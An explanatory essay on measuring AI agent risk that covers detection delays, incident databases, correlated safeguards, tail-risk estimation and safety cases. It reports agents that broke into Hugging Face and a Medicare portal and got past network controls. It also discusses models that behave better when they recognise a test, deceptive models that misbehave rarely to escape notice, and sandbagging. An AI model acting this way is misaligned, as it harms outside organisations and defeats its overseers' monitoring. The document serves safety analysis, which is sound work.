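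Drift alarms warn that conditions have changed. If 1,000 of the agent's daily tasks normally involve live databases, an operator could set an alarm at 1,100. If tasks were independent, chance alone would trigger it about once in three years. With 200 such alarms, the operator would get about one false alarm a week, and ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends would add more. A drift alarm can't show that anything has failed, and a dangerous new fault may not trigger one. Its best use is deciding when to repeat the tests and read more logs.

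### Time to detection and containment

Time to detection runs from the start of a failure until somebody recognises it. Time to containment runs from that recognition until the failure can do no further harm. The distinction matters because the delays have different remedies.

At AISI, the agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed until a security alert on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI caught the activity through general monitoring of network traffic. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, but now plans to add some.

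OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | Incident leaders still did not understand the significance of the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that it could continue |
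| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | They rebuilt the service, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity linked to the same service | Staff began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later |

The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents to it only on 20 July.

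Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The monitoring tools did raise alerts in June and early July, so a more sensitive tool might not have helped. Detection also depended on the staff who judged the alerts, just as it depends on the analysts who review suspicious attachments. The staff's decision of 27 June looks bad in hindsight, but an evaluation of hacking skills naturally sets off security alerts, so judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

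Containment was also too slow. After the alert of 19 July, agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's own research systems before anyone took the first steps to stop the runs.

OpenAI had mostly used its monitor for models' written reasoning on internal coding work, and much less on research runs like these. It has since extended the monitor and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because it calls for a pause when staff are uncertain, whereas in June the evaluation continued.

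OpenAI also claims that the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it rests on a case OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI could provide stronger evidence by planting new kinds of violation in live research runs and reporting the share detected, the delay and the number of false alarms. METR's investigation can't confirm or refute the claim, because it did not cover OpenAI's response or planned remedies.

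OpenAI's claims about its products need similar care. In preliminary experiments, the company found that the safeguards used in its coding product could reduce agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. But the absolute rate matters more to customers. If agents attacked such systems in 5% of runs without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave attacks in one run in 2,000.

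OpenAI took much longer to discover a breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, about 54 days after it happened. It took another 29 days to email the government agency responsible, and the agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours.

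The agency had not detected the breach either. The government's inquiry will examine why, according to Jose and Thomas in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have responded better.

Information Age reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body before it turned to the Medicare portal. If OpenAI had stopped runs after an attempt to get around access controls, it might have prevented the breach.

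First assessments of severity can also be wrong. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords. By the end of the month, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the agent had retrieved credentials but no individual patient records. Incident records should therefore keep each assessment with its date.

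An average time to detection covers only the failures somebody has found. If OpenAI finds more breaches from June while reviewing old logs, its average will rise even if its monitoring has improved. Operators should report the average separately for failures that began after each change in monitoring, and use planted failures to estimate how many they still miss.

### What incident databases leave out

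Public databases collect known AI failures so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on news reports. These databases are a good source of hazards to test for but a poor basis for comparing systems or measuring trends.

The first problem is under-reporting. A database built from news could not have included the Medicare breach for three months, until it became public in late September. The News' *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes of records, at more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations. Few outsiders could have found those cases, because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

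However, not all 100 notifications are confirmed breaches. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* explains that OpenAI also contacts organisations when it sees a possible weakness, without confirming that an agent got in. Among the first four Australian bodies on OpenAI's list, the cases ranged from the Medicare breach to a download of statistics that appear to have been public already. A database with one entry per notification would count these cases equally.

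Incident databases also don't record exposure, meaning how much the systems are used. If recorded incidents double in a year while the number of agent tasks grows tenfold, the recorded rate per task falls by 80%, but a reader of the database sees only the doubling.

When a database includes only failures that make the news, it can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose one company's agent causes 1,000 failures and journalists report 1% of them, while a more famous company's agent causes 100 and journalists report 20%. The database will contain 10 failures for the first agent and 20 for the second. If both agents did the same number of tasks, the first would be ten times as likely to fail, despite having half as many entries. Comparing two databases to estimate the number of missing cases, as with the two red teams, won't solve this, because both databases tend to miss the same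 unreported failures.

Aviation has a better system for reporting near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The regulator, the FAA, generally waives penalties for people who report their unintentional violations within ten days, though this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed, and NASA, which receives the reports, can't punish them.

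Those reports are voluntary too, and NASA warns that their number gives only a minimum for how common a problem is. Airlines can calculate how often a mistake happens from data recorded automatically on every flight, along with known numbers of flights and hours, and use pilots' reports to learn why it happened.

AI companies already have the equivalent of flight data in their logs. They could publish the number of agent tasks, the number of blocked actions by severity and the share of logs they have searched. The AI industry has no equally established confidential scheme through which an engineer could explain, without fear of punishment, why they let an evaluation continue. Legal duties to report serious incidents mostly leave out near misses.

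Companies also need a reason to let outsiders investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, which METR acknowledges could take weeks or months. METR also admits that, when it wrote its report on OpenAI, it knew its findings might discourage other companies from inviting researchers in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator who depends on the company's invitation has less freedom than an air accident investigator, who has a legal right to examine the wreckage.

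## Why the risk of catastrophe resists a single number

Someone deciding whether to release a system wants to know the chance of a failure that hasn't happened yet, preferably as a single figure such as 0.1% a year. More testing reduces the statistical error in that figure but leaves other doubts. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on 20 years of this problem in safety-critical software. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the outputs then became more important.

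### An event that nobody defined

A probability can be estimated only for a defined event. A test of whether an AI agent wrongly deletes data counts every other outcome as a success, even if the agent quietly changes the amounts on a customer's invoices. Running a billion more tasks would improve the estimate for deletions but still give no estimate for falsified invoices.

Testers could define the event as "any catastrophic action", but then the judge has to recognise one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, does theoretical research on AI safety. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a "catastrophe detector" that can tell whether a proposed action would cause large-scale harm, but says nobody yet knows how to build a good one. Developers would use the detector in training and to estimate risk, because checking every action after release would cost too much.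 ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model check the stronger one. If the weaker model has a small chance of noticing a harmful action, the risk estimate will be too low but still useful. If it has no chance, and the stronger model can predict this, the estimate can be zero even for a dangerous system.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the agent has two safeguards, a permission check and a monitor, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.001 × 0.001, or one use in a million. Now suppose that 1% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, such as an expired security certificate. The chance that both fail is

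(0.01 × 0.001) + (0.99 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000011,

which is 11 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. The table also adds a third safeguard of the same quality, on the assumption that a shared cause disables all three.

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Two safeguards: joint failures per million uses | Three safeguards: joint failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
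| 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

With a 1% share, the third safeguard barely helps. An operator would gain more by finding a safeguard that doesn't depend on the certificate.

A feasible test is unlikely to reveal the shared cause. If that cause accounts for 1% of failures, a test of 10,000 uses would show no joint failure about 90% of the time. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty in aircraft software that runs three separately written programs and takes a majority vote. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together in about 3 of every trillion runs. At one run per second, the system's chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

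In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Experiments like this can refute independence for fairly unreliable programs, but they can't establish it for programs that almost never fail together, because the test would take centuries. An operator that uses copies of one language model as both agent and monitor has more reason to worry about joint failures, since whatever misleads one copy may also mislead the other.

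The CrowdStrike outage shows how a security tool can itself be the shared cause of many failures. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The fault was in a content update, a file that describes suspicious behaviour, not in a learned model's judgement. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update used a format with 21 input fields, but the software on each machine supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing field.

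CrowdStrike had several layers of checks, but its tests and the first updates in this format had all used a wildcard in the last field, so the software had never tried to read that field. The program that validated updates was also written to expect all 21 inputs. Customers had redundancy too, but a main server and its backup could crash together if both ran Falcon.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Risk also depends on the size of the loss, and an average loss can be very hard to estimate. Suppose that every incident costs at least $10,000, and that larger losses follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.1:

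chance that a loss exceeds x = (10,000 / x)^1.1.

The true mean is 10,000 × 1.1 / 0.1, or $110,000, but about 53% of it comes from the costliest one in 1,000 incidents, those above about $5.3 million. A sample of 1,000 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and if it contains one or two, they are usually far smaller than the largest possible. A typical sample of 1,000 therefore averages about $60,000.

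In large samples, the average loss falls below the true mean about ten times out of eleven. Otherwise, the sample includes an enormous loss that makes the average too high, sometimes many times too high. More data improves the estimate very slowly. A typical average would come within 10% of the true mean only after more than 10 billion incidents.

An analyst who knew that the losses followed a Pareto distribution could estimate the exponent instead. With 1,000 incidents, a 95% interval would run from about 1.03 to 1.17, which corresponds to means from about $340,000 down to $69,000. At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite. Real losses have some upper limit, but the mean then depends on where the analyst sets that limit. With the exponent at 1.1, a cap of $1 billion gives a mean of about $78,000, and a cap of $1 trillion gives about $94,000.

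### Conditions that change or that an opponent chooses

A system's failure rate depends on the conditions it runs in. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's software had been on customers' machines for months and did no harm until an update used the last field. More tests with the earlier updates would have passed and made the software look more reliable than it was.

Attackers change conditions on purpose. The Alignment Research Center points out that users can search for harmful inputs with more resources than the developer's testers had. A risk estimate can also affect the behaviour it describes. If a company calculates a 1% chance of a successful attack this year and removes a safeguard because the risk looks low, attackers may notice and try more often, which would make the 1% estimate too low.

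### Models that recognise a test

Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported that leading models can often distinguish tests from real use, and that some behave better when they identify a situation as a test. The size of the effect varies between models and tests, so no single correction works for all test results.

Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but does something harmful in one of every 1,000 tasks it takes to be real. Its measured rate of harm is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, which is 20 times too low. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero however many tests the developer ran.

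A hostile model could pass tests without recognising them. The Alignment Research Center notes that it could take harmful actions at random, rarely enough to escape notice in training. At one harmful action per 10 million tasks, a test of a million tasks has a 90% chance of finding none, but a year of deployment with 365 million tasks would include about 36 harmful actions.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block further work. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders used in training. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to stop writing it down, and developers would lose a way of noticing that the model had recognised a test.

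### Estimating tail risk from a network's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from a network's structure, without finding an input that causes one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the advantage with a detector that flags an output only if three conditions hold. Suppose each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the chance of all three is one in 10^18. Measuring the three rates separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing all three together would take about 10^18.

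The saving depends on the conditions being independent, as the calculation for two safeguards did. If a shared cause triggers all three conditions in 1% of the cases where one of them holds, the true probability of all three is about one in 100 million, or 10 billion times the estimate. ARC therefore wants an algorithm that finds such causes. ARC expects that the explanation of a network could be as large as the network itself and make no sense to a human.

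Even a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophic behaviour could separate a deceptive model from a harmless one. A deceptive model that almost always recognises tests will still have some chance of making a mistake. Alignment Research Center argues that such a model should therefore be far more likely to behave catastrophically on test inputs than a harmless model, which is very unlikely to produce a complex harmful plan by accident.

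One way to estimate the probability of a harmful output is to start with a probability distribution over inputs, such as a bell curve, and calculate approximately how each layer of the network transforms it. The estimate is then read from the distribution at the last layer. ARC considers this method fundamentally flawed, partly because it doesn't keep track of how earlier layers produced their results. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the next computes the same answer again and checks whether the two agree. They always agree, but the method calculates as if they were two independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

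Risk estimates can also be wrong when conditions differ from those in testing. A deceptive model might misbehave only when it receives an input that its testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. An estimate based on the testers' inputs would then miss the danger.

In ARC's early experiments on small language models, Wu and Hilton found that methods based on internal activations beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best.

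*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Its method starts with bell-curve approximations of the network's activations and tracks how the activations depart from them. For a fixed depth and under certain conditions, the method provably needs fewer calculations than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. On networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

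The method in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* had a greater advantage over sampling when events were rare. N samples are nearly useless for estimating the probability of an event much rarer than one in N. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than one in N, with an error below 30%.

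These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates patterns that the method doesn't track, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still looking for a way to include them. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of tiny models. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, it says that merely matching sampling would be "a major research breakthrough". The models that companies release have billions of parameters, so the method can't yet inform decisions about them.

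### Event trees and expert judgement

Nuclear engineers have long had to assess the risk of accidents without waiting for them to happen. In probabilistic risk assessment, they break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. An event tree starts with a triggering event and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence, and adding the chances of the harmful sequences gives the total chance of harm.

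An illustrative branch for the AI agent could combine log data with expert judgement:

| Step | Low | Central | High | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful delete commands per year | 3,000 | 3,650 | 4,500 | Command logs |
| Permission check lets a command through | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Planted commands, expert judgement |
| No usable backup survives | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Expert judgement |
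| Permanent losses per year | 0.00003 | 0.0037 | 0.45 | Product of the rows above |

The extremes differ by a factor of 15,000. If the errors at each step are independent, they are unlikely to all go in the same direction, so analysts usually draw a random value for each step and repeat the calculation thousands of times. If the ranges for the two safeguards are 90% ranges, symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of the results fall between one loss in 7,000 years and one in 10. The central estimate is one in 270 years, but the average of the results is about one in 40 because a few high values raise it.

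The backup row is the most doubtful. It gives the probability that backups fail *given* that a wrongful command has got through. If the agent's credentials also give it access to the backups, that probability could be close to one, and the central estimate would rise from one loss in 270 years to about one in three years. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the production database and the backups together.

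Expert elicitation is a structured way to fill in such rows. In a Delphi study, experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons anonymously and then revise their estimates. A facilitator can also test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those whose 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, but such questions are hard to find for AI catastrophes. Experts may also agree because they rely on the same few papers and make the same mistake.

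Researchers have started to build such models for AI. In March 2025, a team at SaferAI, a French non-profit, described a pilot study in which experts used results from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to estimate probabilities in an attack scenario. In December 2025, SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The models' inputs include the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the resulting harm. Human experts in a Delphi study and language models simulating experts estimated how these inputs change with benchmark scores. The researchers then ran random simulations to obtain ranges.

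The results suggest that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and extends them to more targets, though with large uncertainties. Comparing human and simulated experts helps check consistency, but language models learn from what people write and may repeat their errors. Checking parts of the risk model against later data, such as whether the number of attacks rose as forecast, would provide better evidence.

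### Scenario bounds and stress tests

An operator can sometimes limit the loss without estimating its probability. If each copy of the agent can reach only one customer's database, and the largest is worth $2 million, a single copy can't destroy more than $2 million of data. This limit, called a scenario bound, holds only if the copies can't share credentials or act together, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did act together.

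A stress test assumes that something has gone wrong and measures what happens next. Bank regulators use this method to check whether a bank would survive a deep recession, without first deciding how likely one is. In a copy of its system, the agent's operator could switch off the permission check, delete a database and time the recovery. If restoring the data takes three days and customers can manage without it for only one, the operator has found a serious problem. A good result applies only to the scenario tested, so the operator should also work backwards and look for the most likely combination of events that would ruin it.

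### Safety cases

A safety case, such as the one Waymo uses for new releases, applies only to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. It can include probabilities, but it must also connect each claim to evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

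Part of a case for the agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deletions never cost a customer more than one hour of data | Hourly backups and monthly recovery drills | A drill in which data stays lost |
| The agent cannot change the backups | Separate credentials and attempts by testers to get past them | A shared administrator account |
| Staff can stop every copy within a minute | Unannounced drills | A copy that keeps running |

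The right-hand column matters because people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models show new and complex behaviour as they become more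 capable.

The proposed cases would cover training against misbehaviour, containment and monitoring. Developers would penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, have models from the current training run attack the test environment to find gaps, and keep records that the agents can't alter. As The Indian Express notes, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover deployment.

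*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the proposal by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A veto is a stronger safeguard than a majority vote, but the reviewers all work for the company and face the same commercial pressure, which is another possible shared cause. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. Outsiders would need to see the arguments in the safety cases to judge them.

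### Is a doubtful number better than none?

Littlewood and Strigini describe respected engineers who reject failure probabilities for design faults and consider it a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion" to demand them. Others defend the status quo by arguing that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, regulators were right to approve software without requiring it.

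Littlewood and Strigini reply that even this dispute is about probability, because the two sides disagree about which practices make accidents less frequent. They want every reliability claim to come with a stated confidence, because accounting for doubt often changes the estimated failure rate. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, but the rate could be one in 100,000 hours if the argument behind that claim is wrong. At that rate, the 1% of doubt alone contributes an average of one failure per 10 million hours, 100 times the claimed limit. Strengthening the argument would reduce this average far more than claiming an even lower limit.

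The event tree shows how numbers can help and how they can mislead. Someone who thinks the backup estimate is too optimistic can put in another figure and see how much the result changes, which a label such as "moderate risk" doesn't allow. But suppose the operator's policy is to release the agent if the chance of a permanent loss is below 1% a year. The central estimate of one in 270, or 0.37%, is under that limit, while the average of about one in 40 is over it. A manager who sees only "0.37%" would approve the release without learning that the decision depended on how an analyst summarised two guesses.

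A measurement can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI suggested adjustable limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity limit might help identify when a model needs closer examination, but it would not give the probability that the model causes harm.

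Ignoring unmeasured risks would be worse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) fully tracks a capability only if its risk meets several criteria, one of which is that it can be measured. The framework puts sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests, in a separate research category. But sandbagging can make other risks look smaller than they are.

The case for publishing numbers is stronger than the case against, provided that they are given as ranges with their sources and assumptions. A single figure for the yearly chance of catastrophe omits this information, which critics need to evaluate the estimate, and it should not be the only basis for a release decision.

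### Deciding with a range

A decision often doesn't require an exact probability. Suppose the agent's work on live databases earns $1 million a year and a permanent loss would cost $100 million. The break-even chance of a loss is then 1% a year, which falls within the range of one in 7,000 to one in 10. Instead of spending months arguing about the estimate, the operator could change the system. If separate backups cut the chance of losing every copy tenfold, the range becomes about one in 70,000 to one in 105, all below 1%. About one in 20 simulated results would still be above 1%, and a company that couldn't survive a $100 million loss should demand a wider margin.

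An operator can use the upper end of an estimated failure range to limit how many tasks an agent performs. Suppose the agent makes an irreversible deletion in between one in 10 million and one in 10,000 database tasks. If the operator accepts a 1% chance of such a deletion during a trial, the trial can include up to 100 tasks. Completing those tasks without an irreversible deletion would provide almost no evidence about the rate, so it wouldn't justify a larger trial.

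Making failures reversible gets around this problem. If reliable backups reduce the cost of a deletion to $2,000, a trial of 300,000 tasks would cause at most about 30 deletions on average, costing $60,000. If it caused none, the upper end of the range would fall to about one in 100,000. Reversibility should also affect how developers release a model, since they can withdraw access to a model on their own servers but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

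In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. This was sensible, but small runs can't rule out behaviour that appears only at a larger scale, so the large run needs its own limits.

A stopping rule states in advance what will halt the work. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The company had earlier halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got past network controls on 20 September. Such rules cost money even when nothing goes wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring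 adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches.

Stopping a failure quickly is not enough if the harm spreads faster. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then millions of machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. If the company had first sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

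The rule also has to cover restarting, because pressure to resume grows with every day of lost revenue. The operator could stop all of the agent's database work the first time a wrongful delete command passes the permission check, even if a backup saves the data. Work would resume only after engineers had found the cause, testers had been unable to reproduce the failure, and someone with no stake in the product had agreed.
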